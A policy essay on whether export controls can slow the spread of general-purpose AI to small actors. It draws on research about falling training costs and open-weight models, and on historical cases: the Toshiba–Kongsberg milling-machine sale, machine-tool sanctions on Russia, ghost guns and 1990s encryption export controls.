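# Can the Spread of General-Purpose AI to Small Actors Be Slowed?

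## What it means to slow the spread of a capability

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who had it first to others. Governments mostly welcome it, but they grow wary when a technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses and military or criminal ones. A precision milling machine can cut parts for a tractor or a missile, and software that keeps bank transfers private can also keep a smuggler's messages private. Since the early Cold War, governments have usually tried to limit such spread through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners.

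General-purpose AI brings the same difficulty. A system that finds software flaws for a company's engineers to fix will find the same flaws for an extortion gang. States and large companies can generally pay for such systems or build their own. Small actors, meaning individuals, criminal or militant groups and small firms, often cannot, and for a while the price alone prevents them from getting one. But they are numerous and hard to monitor, so once the price falls, little else may prevent them.

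### What a control acts on

Controls on the spread of a capability can restrict four things. The first is hardware and materials, such as machine tools, enriched uranium or computer chips. The second is files and designs that people can copy, such as blueprints and source code. The third is know-how, much of which is tacit knowledge, or skill that people gain through practice and cannot get from written instructions. The fourth is access to a service, where the customer uses something that stays on the supplier's premises.

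These controls fail in different ways. Each chip has to be made and shipped, which gives inspectors a chance to find it. A file is easy to copy, and its owner cannot recall the copies. Know-how moves with the people who have it, usually slowly. A supplier can cut off a service within hours, but only for customers it can identify. All of these controls are also weaker when a supplier outside them offers an equivalent product, a condition known as foreign availability.

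All four levers exist in AI. A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which a fairly short program uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the core of training as fitting a predictor to a large body of data. The program guesses the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. This stage is called pretraining, and it is followed by reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that the later stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Both stages use compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. Running a finished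 model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged and needs far less hardware.

A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own or a cloud company's servers and let users send in questions (a hosted model), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). The choice affects safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A host can tighten a filter or ban a customer, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to refuse less. So the chips are hardware, the weights are a file, knowing how to train a large model is know-how, and a hosted model is a service.

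### Judging a control by the delay it causes

Few controls stop a technology permanently, so whether one did is a poor test of its worth. Delay is still valuable because defenders can use the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It is better to ask whom a control delayed, for how long, what burdens it imposed, and whether the control or something else caused the delay.

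Cause is the easiest of these to get wrong. If a militant group goes ten years under an embargo without acquiring some weapon, the embargo may have stopped it, or the group may have lacked a chemist or preferred rifles. Only a comparison can show whether the embargo was the cause, for instance with buyers it did not cover. Averages also mislead, because the same rule can delay a rich state by a few months and a hobbyist by a decade. Part of the burden falls on people with lawful uses, who pay more, wait longer or buy from a foreign competitor.

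How long a delay can last depends on what a government is trying to hold back. Toner separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The frontier is whatever the best models can do at a given date, and it becomes more expensive to reach as it advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-hungry models grows about fivefold a year. Few organisations can keep pace with that, so a government can watch them. A fixed capability stays the same over time. Toner's examples are models that could guide a beginner through attacking the American power grid or making smallpox at home. Such a capability is most expensive when somebody first achieves it, and it keeps getting cheaper afterwards.

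Toner compares this with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which the uranium needed for a small weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors only need to watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks chip controls could realistically reduce the number of players able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but calls them useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight GPUs (the processors that run AI models) in a basement.

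Misuse by small actors is mostly a fixed-capability problem. A gang that wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model good enough to do so. The existence of better models matters to the gang only if the hospital uses one for defence.

### Who gains when costs fall

That exception is central to the framework in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper starts with the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, or by a factor of nearly four each year. Such costs fall because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result.

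Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of improving efficiency. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given sum buys more performance each year, so the richest actors also advance. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with some "Capability X", followed by the company and later the individual. By then the large investor has gone well past X. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among a few rich developers, who can warn others and may have stronger models to defend with.

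Relaxing the paper's assumptions mostly favours the leaders. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. But performance ceilings reduce their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since. A lead also doesn't guarantee a defence, because a very good protein model may still not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

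Researchers at MIT think ceilings, or something close to them, are the normal case. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use a standard empirical law for it:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 / compute^0.155

Training a model with ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the reducible part of its loss. One analysis compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one who starts at the same level but spends 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year). On these figures, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then closes, because the larger developer's extra spending buys ever smaller improvements while shared progress keeps improving the smaller developer's models. Under an older version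 of the scaling law, the gap peaks at about ten years. A check against real models gave mixed results. Models within a fixed price range for use had converged on the best ones, but in a rougher comparison by model size, the gap looked steady or growing.

Loss may be the wrong thing to measure, and the same group addressed this objection a year later. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap eventually closes on any score with an upper limit. On a score without one, it closes only if the score grows extraordinarily slowly with compute. Small developers therefore catch up on the share of one-hour tasks a model completes, which cannot exceed 100%, but the leaders can stay ahead on the length of the longest task it can manage, which has no upper limit. Chess can be scored both ways. A budget phone now beats any human champion, but a chess engine with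 more compute may keep improving against other engines.

The two papers disagree less about small actors than their titles suggest. Where harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability, both Pilz and colleagues and Fogelson and colleagues expect the ability to reach developers on small budgets. They disagree about what the leaders will still have when that happens. The speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders, for example, may have no ceiling, and a rich defender could keep an advantage in them.

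### How long a small actor waits

Simple arithmetic gives a feel for the delays. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a capability costs C = $100 million to train today and that an actor has B = $100,000. If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, it stands at C/k^t after t years. The actor can afford it once that figure has dropped to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

Now add a control that triples the cost, perhaps by forcing the actor to buy smuggled chips. It lengthens the wait by ln(3)/ln(k) years.

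| Annual fall in cost (k) | Wait without a control | Extra wait if a control triples the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10.0 years | 19 months |
| 3× | 6.3 years | 12 months |
| 10× | 3.0 years | under 6 months |
| 20× | 2.3 years | about 4 months |
| 50× | 1.8 years | about 3 months |

The extra wait does not depend on how rich the actor is or how expensive the capability was. To gain five years, a control would have to multiply the cost by 243 at k = 3 and by 100,000 at k = 10, far beyond any plausible smuggling premium. Slowing the decline in cost, for example by keeping training methods secret, works better. Halving k from 10 to 5 stretches the three-year wait to 4.3 years. An official could easily credit the control with the actor's whole wait, which is about three and a half years at k = 10, even though three of those years would have passed without it.

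Nobody knows k precisely. Most researchers estimate only how fast the required compute falls, without counting changes in chip prices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves roughly 1.3 times a year, so if the required compute falls threefold in a year, the dollar cost falls nearly fourfold. For compute alone, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates close to three or four.

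Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, counting all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to keep the power to restrain AI development, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It traces the models that reached each capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The forecast for the following year is a factor of 20, with an interval from 2 to 200.

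The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The threefold figure covers pretraining up to 2023. The higher figures include later training stages and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Anyone catching up can use distillation, so the higher figures are probably more accurate for small actors. But the data are thin. Ho notes that one pair of models, released a month apart, would imply an annual improvement by a factor of five to the twelfth power.

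There are reasons to adjust estimates of k both down and up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scale, so k may be smaller for a developer with little compute than the headline rates suggest. That result rests on small experiments and a long extrapolation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a sign that k may be rising, though loss does not measure k directly, since it also falls when a company spends more, and small actors benefit only from methods that spread outside the company. For now, ten is a reasonable central figure for k, and three is a cautious one.

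### What publishing the weights changes

The arithmetic above assumes that the small actor has to train the model, which is unnecessary if the weights are published. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. It also puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

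C in the formula then drops from $100 million to the price of a download and the use of a few processors. If that is less than the actor's $100,000, the wait is zero, whatever the value of k. The individual in Pilz and colleagues' example, who would have reached Capability X last, gets it on the day of release. That date depends on a decision by some developer who could afford the training. Fogelson and colleagues note that open-weight models have often matched proprietary ones within a year.

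For the thief, at least, stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as their publication would. Barnett allows that authorities might still step in if only a limited group holds a copy, though verifying that nobody had passed it on would be extremely difficult. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, recalling it is unrealistic. A small actor then needs only enough hardware to run the model and enough skill to use its output.

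## Machine tools: the Cold War embargo and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union four milling machines, each two storeys high and weighing over 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The United States and its allies had by then embargoed such sales for three decades. The sale went through even though large machine tools ought to be easier to control than most dual-use goods, since they are expensive, few firms make them, and nobody can copy one like a file of model weights.

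### Why a submarine needs a nine-axis machine

A milling machine shapes metal by moving a rotating cutter against it. *War Machine* (2024), a study by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, explains how computer numerical control (CNC) automates this work. A control unit converts a program into electrical signals, which drive the motors that position the cutter and the metal. An axis is an independent direction in which the machine can move or turn the cutter or the metal. Two axes are enough to cut a flat outline. But a propeller blade twists and changes thickness along its length, so the cutter has to tilt as it travels, and the machine must coordinate several axes at once. Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 had nine axes and could shape propellers 30 feet across.

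Navies care about the accuracy of the blade because sonar operators listen for propellers, and smoother, more precise blades are quieter. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes two sources of propeller noise: cavitation, which blades cause by changing the pressure of the surrounding water, and the tone a blade makes as it cuts through the wake of the hull's fins. An acoustics expert whom Wrubel cites said that one watt of propeller noise in the Strait of Gibraltar was audible off the coast of Virginia.

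### CoCom

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan organised the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Delegates met in Paris and kept three secret lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed an exception, which normally required every member's consent.

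CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each member government licensed its own exporters, ran its own customs checks and decided which cases to bring to CoCom in Paris. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. According to Wrubel, Norway had six officials overseeing export licences while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

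The system gave honest firms a reason to resent it. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then agreed because a French firm was offering the same thing. CoCom still rejected the request, since France had never admitted to selling comparable presses. The American firm lost the order, and the Soviets got their presses from France.

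### The sale

Toshiba Machine had a similar grievance. In the mid-1970s it refused a Soviet offer for advanced milling machines, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled the order. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* takes this story from an investigation that an American law firm conducted for the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, which had some interest in spreading the blame. When Soviet officials hinted at a new order in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the manager in charge of exports to do whatever it took to win it.

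The Soviets now had a pressing reason to buy, because a spy ring led by the US Navy's John Walker had warned them that American forces were tracking their submarines by propeller noise. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine. A large trading house, C. Itoh, brokered the export. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control computers and the software for designing and cutting propellers. In 1981 the parties signed contracts for four nine-axis machines, at about $17 million, with five years of service and spare parts.

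Both manufacturers obtained export licences. CoCom rules barred sales of milling machines with more than two axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was shipping a two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers would run less capable equipment. When Soviet buyers visited, engineers demonstrated the simple functions during working hours and the more advanced ones after everyone else had gone home.

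The machines were delivered in 1983 and 1984. Two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983. In a further $10.7 million deal, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling equipment. These were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

Accounts of how the sale was discovered conflict. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had worked out what happened from a series of clues. The discovery did not lead to quick action. According to the chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's article in the agency's internal journal, Japan rejected American complaints twice in 1986, the second time using information that Toshiba had supplied. Meanwhile, employees burned records in the factory furnaces.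 Japan admitted the violation only in mid-1987, after a Detroit newspaper had published the story and police had raided the company.

Prosecutors could not charge anyone for selling the machines because a three-year time limit had expired. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that in March 1988 a Tokyo court instead convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives over later shipments of parts and software. The court fined the company about $15,700 and suspended both prison sentences. MITI's one-year ban on the company's trade with communist countries cost it far more, an estimated $100 million or more in lost exports.

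A Tokyo court ruled in 1969 that MITI had no legal power to restrict exports for CoCom's reasons, but the ministry kept restricting them and exporters rarely objected, according to a study of Japan's reforms by the Nomos Corporation, a Washington consultancy. Japan's 1987 amendments let MITI restrict exports on security grounds, raised the maximum sentence and the time limit for prosecution from three years to five, and made attempted violations punishable. MITI's licensing staff grew from 40 to 103. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and drafted a stricter export law. The Reagan administration blamed weak national controls and opposed sanctions on the two firms (Reagan Library, 1987), but Congress imposed them in August 1988.

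Toshiba Machine was one of several suppliers. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

A Pentagon source told reporters in 1987 that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. Countering that gain would supposedly cost the United States $25–30 billion. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the true figure was largely unknown.

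The main objection is that Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the machines were ready. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, the Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki dates the start of this change to about 1980. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest attack submarines, the Sierra and Akula classes. Shipyards had launched the first of these by mid-1984, and Kumagai said technicians did not finish testing the machines until that autumn. Soviet engineers had also muffled engines and reduced the noise of water flowing through pumps and around the hull. Polmar still expected the machines to cause trouble in the long run by making good propellers cheaper and faster to produce.

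Toshiba also argued that the Soviets already had what they needed. Its employees reported seeing French propeller-milling machines when they installed Toshiba's in 1983. An American official, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, agreed that the French machines were there but said the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". That claim is hard to reconcile with Aoki's and Polmar's dates, and American officials later contradicted one another about when the submarines became quieter.

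The public evidence does not settle which side was right, so it is unclear how much the embargo achieved. If the French machines were good enough, Toshiba Machine's refusal in the 1970s delayed the Soviet navy very little; otherwise, the navy waited most of a decade for better ones.

The officials who argued about the sale also had other aims. The CIA analyst recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology. State and Defense officials used them to press Japan and Norway for stricter controls, and some in Congress used them to stoke anger over the trade deficit with Japan. When the agency later found strong but inconclusive evidence against Toshiba Corporation itself, over microelectronics, the administration pressed the agency to revise its assessment. The largest damage estimates came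 from these disputes, which is a good reason to be suspicious of them.

### What the embargo as a whole delayed

The best-known figure for CoCom's effect comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls. In 1978 he estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with current American controls on China. His figure is the size of the whole lead, though people sometimes read it as the delay CoCom caused. The controls accounted for an unknown part of that lead.

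Even the size of the American lead is uncertain. Using documents from a KGB defector, the Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure for 1978, unless the two estimates measured different things. Philip Hanson, whose history of Soviet technology imports is a standard work, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

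Hanson's caution makes sense because so much Western technology reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The embargo's members also granted one another thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. An American firm, Bryant Grinder, used one of these exceptions to sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, and the machines probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

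*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes most of the Soviet lag to poor absorption, meaning that factories could not make good use of the technology they acquired. Managers risked missing their quotas if they stopped a production line to learn a new method. Engineers who copied a Western plant usually finished after the West had adopted newer technology. At one chemical works, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add evidence from Soviet archives that agencies competed for the same smuggled computers. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM machine.

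Galeev and Sastry nevertheless conclude that CoCom worked. The two views can be reconciled. A factory that cannot copy a machine has to keep buying machines, parts and advice, so an embargo can withhold more from it. The same embargo would do less against a country whose firms learn quickly. There is no similar country with the same planners and free access to Western suppliers to compare with the Soviet Union, so the evidence shows at most that CoCom probably worked.

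### The Bucy Report and the turn to know-how

By the mid-1970s, American officials had begun to suspect that they were controlling the wrong exports. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, proposed concentrating controls on design and manufacturing know-how. "Technology is not science and it is not products," the task force wrote. A country that learns to make computers can produce as many as it likes and improve them, while one that buys a finished computer has a single machine that ages.

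It recommended that officials give priority to controlling three kinds of export: detailed design and manufacturing instructions, "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing, and products that come with extensive technical information about their use. The Toshiba–Kongsberg deal included all three. Besides the machines, the buyers got software, a service contract and a good deal of training, without which they might not have been able to use the machines properly. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Kumagai, who interpreted for the Toshiba Machine technicians, said that Soviet staff at one shipyard watched each day's installation and repeated it that night on machines nearby, returning exhausted in the morning.

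The proposal was sound, but the controls were hard to keep narrow. Officials can often tell a military truck from a civilian one, but making a good circuit takes the same knowledge whether it ends up in a missile or a cash register. The Pentagon turned the report into a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered fifteen broad fields and ran to 800 pages by the 1980s. The task force had also argued for controlling ordinary commercial computers, because their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, although anyone could buy one in a shop. Longer lists meant more licences to check and more lost sales for the allies, and CoCom depended on their cooperation.

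### Machine tools in Russia since 2022

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is weaker. Its 42 members, including Russia, share a control list that includes high-precision machines of the kind that can make parts for uranium centrifuges. But each member decides for itself what to license, so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the allies relied on their own laws. The European Union's rules now cover nearly every CNC machine bound for Russia.

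Russia looked vulnerable to such a ban because its own machine-tool industry had collapsed in the 1990s, and in the mid-2010s it imported as much as 90% of its machine tools. C4ADS found that the new controls closed many direct routes, but brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates took over much of the trade. Some sold second-hand machines from dealers in countries that support Ukraine, which suggests that Russian buyers had trouble getting new ones. A few suppliers kept selling to Russia much as before. Russian customs data show that a Taiwanese company had sent its Moscow affiliate 123 shipments of CNC machines by the end of 2023, 36 of them after Taiwan tightened its controls.

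China replaced much of what the allies withheld. The Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a think tank, put China's share of Russian machine-tool imports in 2023 and 2024 at 80–90%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. Euromaidan Press reports another count by the council, of 62%. Either figure means that Russia could buy machine tools from outside the allied controls on a scale the Soviets never could.

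Western technology also still reaches Russia, often inside Chinese machines. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) cites documents obtained by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, which show that many machines from one German-Chinese maker had Siemens control systems. Vivdych's *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (2026) reports that of 30 foreign-made items Ukrainian intelligence identified at Russian arms plants in October 2026, 17 came from outside China. Older machines are also still in use. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, uses leaked files to show that more than 50 Russian defence companies used German, Swiss and Swedish equipment, which a Russian firm maintained throughout the war. Those machines need spare parts, so suppliers keep some control over them years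 after the sale.

Enforcement has followed slowly. In April 2026, more than four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU used its anti-circumvention power for the first time. It banned exports of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan, whose government had persistently failed to stop them going on to Russia (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). The same month, reporters for the investigative outlet VSquare (2026) tried to get a Polish machine tool to Russia through a Turkish intermediary and found it simple.

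Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian organisations that want stricter enforcement, and they have more reason to publicise the machines that got through than the orders that failed. Nobody has measured how many machines Russia would have bought without the controls. The most likely effect is that Russian factories pay more, wait longer and depend more heavily on China, all of which a state at war can tolerate.

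### Desktop mills and home-made guns

An individual could never have bought an MBP-110, which cost $4–5 million, or found much use for one. But the price of small CNC machines has fallen sharply, and making a working pistol takes far less precision than making a silent propeller. In Toner's terms, making a pistol is a fixed capability. In 2014 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, introduced a desktop mill for finishing gun parts at home, priced at about $1,200. Export licences have little bearing on domestic sales of such a machine.

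US federal law generally lets people make guns for their own use without a serial number. Companies took advantage of this by selling kits of nearly finished parts without the background checks that apply to finished guns. Police submitted about 1,600 such "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency ruled that many kits count as firearms, so sellers need a licence and must add serial numbers, keep records and check buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, but left open whether it could lawfully cover every kit.

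Court filings in that case described recoveries of ghost guns levelling off or falling in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore after the rule took effect. State bans and lawsuits against kit makers were also pushing recoveries down, and gun crime was falling generally, so the rule accounts for only part of the change. It probably deters people who want an untraceable gun quickly and have no workshop skills. Someone with patience and a mill can start from plain metal, which no seller has to register. California also restricts mills designed mainly for making guns, but a general-purpose mill can do the same work. People can make their own guns even under strict national gun laws, as did the man who killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022.

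Designs have been even harder to control. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its files for a 3D-printed pistol, saying that posting them online might break arms export rules. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed available on file-sharing sites.

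## Encryption: export limits on software in the 1990s

The State Department was applying arms export rules to software twenty years before it acted against Defense Distributed's pistol files. Until late 1996, it treated most encryption programs as munitions. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, this military speciality was becoming something online shops needed too.

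### Why key length matters

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the cipher (the scrambling method) has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could have cracked a 40-bit key in about a month. The other times in this table follow from that estimate by multiplication.

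| Key length | Possible keys | Search on a 1992 personal computer | Search on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 month | under 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 5,500 years | 2 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.4 million years | 17 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^25 years | 2.6 × 10^19 years |

Searching all 128-bit keys would take far longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10^10 years, and no plausible improvement in computers would make it practical. A longer key requires almost no extra computing from the user. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a 56-bit key protects data for 24 years longer than a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key protects it for 132 years longer.

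These figures apply to ciphers in which both parties share one secret key. Public-key ciphers let strangers communicate without first agreeing on a secret key. They need longer keys because attackers have shortcuts, such as factoring a large number. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit shared key with a public key of roughly 650 bits.

### From munition to retail product

American officials first tried to control knowledge of encryption. After academics invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s, the government sought the power to treat cryptographic research as secret from the moment it was created, a power it already claimed over atomic energy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the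 agency their papers, which left encryption products as the remaining target for controls.

An encryption product classed as a munition needed an individual export licence that named the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a software company that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was. The State Department, which licensed munitions, did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad, as the Commerce Department did when it licensed dual-use goods.

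In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau doubt that either side liked the limit. Keys that short could not protect a company's plans, but their widespread use would still have troubled the NSA, whose equipment had only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording.

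In 1993 the government proposed an 80-bit cipher, known as Clipper, with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few adopted it. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended looser export rules.

The administration loosened the export limits only a little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996 but told the department to keep ignoring whether similar products were available abroad. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery within two years. Under key recovery, a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of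 any length.

In September 1998 the administration dropped the promise for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. That December it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, which the arrangement had not previously restricted. But each member made its own licensing decisions, and European governments had little wish to help keep encryption weak because they had begun to suspect that the United States was spying on their companies.

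A bill to remove most of the controls gained 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives and passed through five committees, although two rewrote it to keep strict limits. The administration gave way before the House could vote. Under rules issued on 14 January 2000, after a single technical review, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost anyone outside seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. People who posted source code online only had to notify the government. Some restrictions remained on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting communications networks.

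### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined well-known techniques with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. According to Phreak FM (2026), an unsigned history, Zimmermann's friends posted it on bulletin boards, the dial-up message systems of the time, and people in Europe, Asia and South America were running it within weeks.

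The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that lasted three years, according to Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*. A grand jury in San Jose heard evidence for over a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect the reason was a book in which MIT Press had published PGP's source code, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment protected the book.

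The State Department applied the same distinction to Philip Karn, an engineer who asked to export a book containing the source code of several ciphers and a diskette with the same code. It allowed the book but refused the diskette. Anyone willing to scan or retype the pages could get around the control with a few days' work.

### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of a new cipher online. People write and read programs as source code, which must be translated for computers into object code that few people can follow. Bernstein sued instead of applying for a licence, arguing that the licensing system restrained speech in advance and violated the First Amendment.

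A federal court in California agreed, first about the State Department's rules and later about the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadlines and did not have to defend a refusal before a judge. The dissenting judge thought most people used encryption code to protect their communications, not to express anything.

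The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion less than five months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After the January 2000 rules appeared, the court sent the case back to the original judges, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein that the new rules allowed the code to be posted online. Diffie and Landau report that the court then declared the case moot, to the government's relief.

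Other courts disagreed with one another. A judge in Washington rejected Karn's constitutional claims and declined to consider his argument that the ciphers were already available abroad, treating it as a foreign policy dispute. In Ohio, law professor Peter Junger lost a similar case in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security might still justify controlling it if the government could show that the harm was real. It returned the case to the lower court to consider the new rules.

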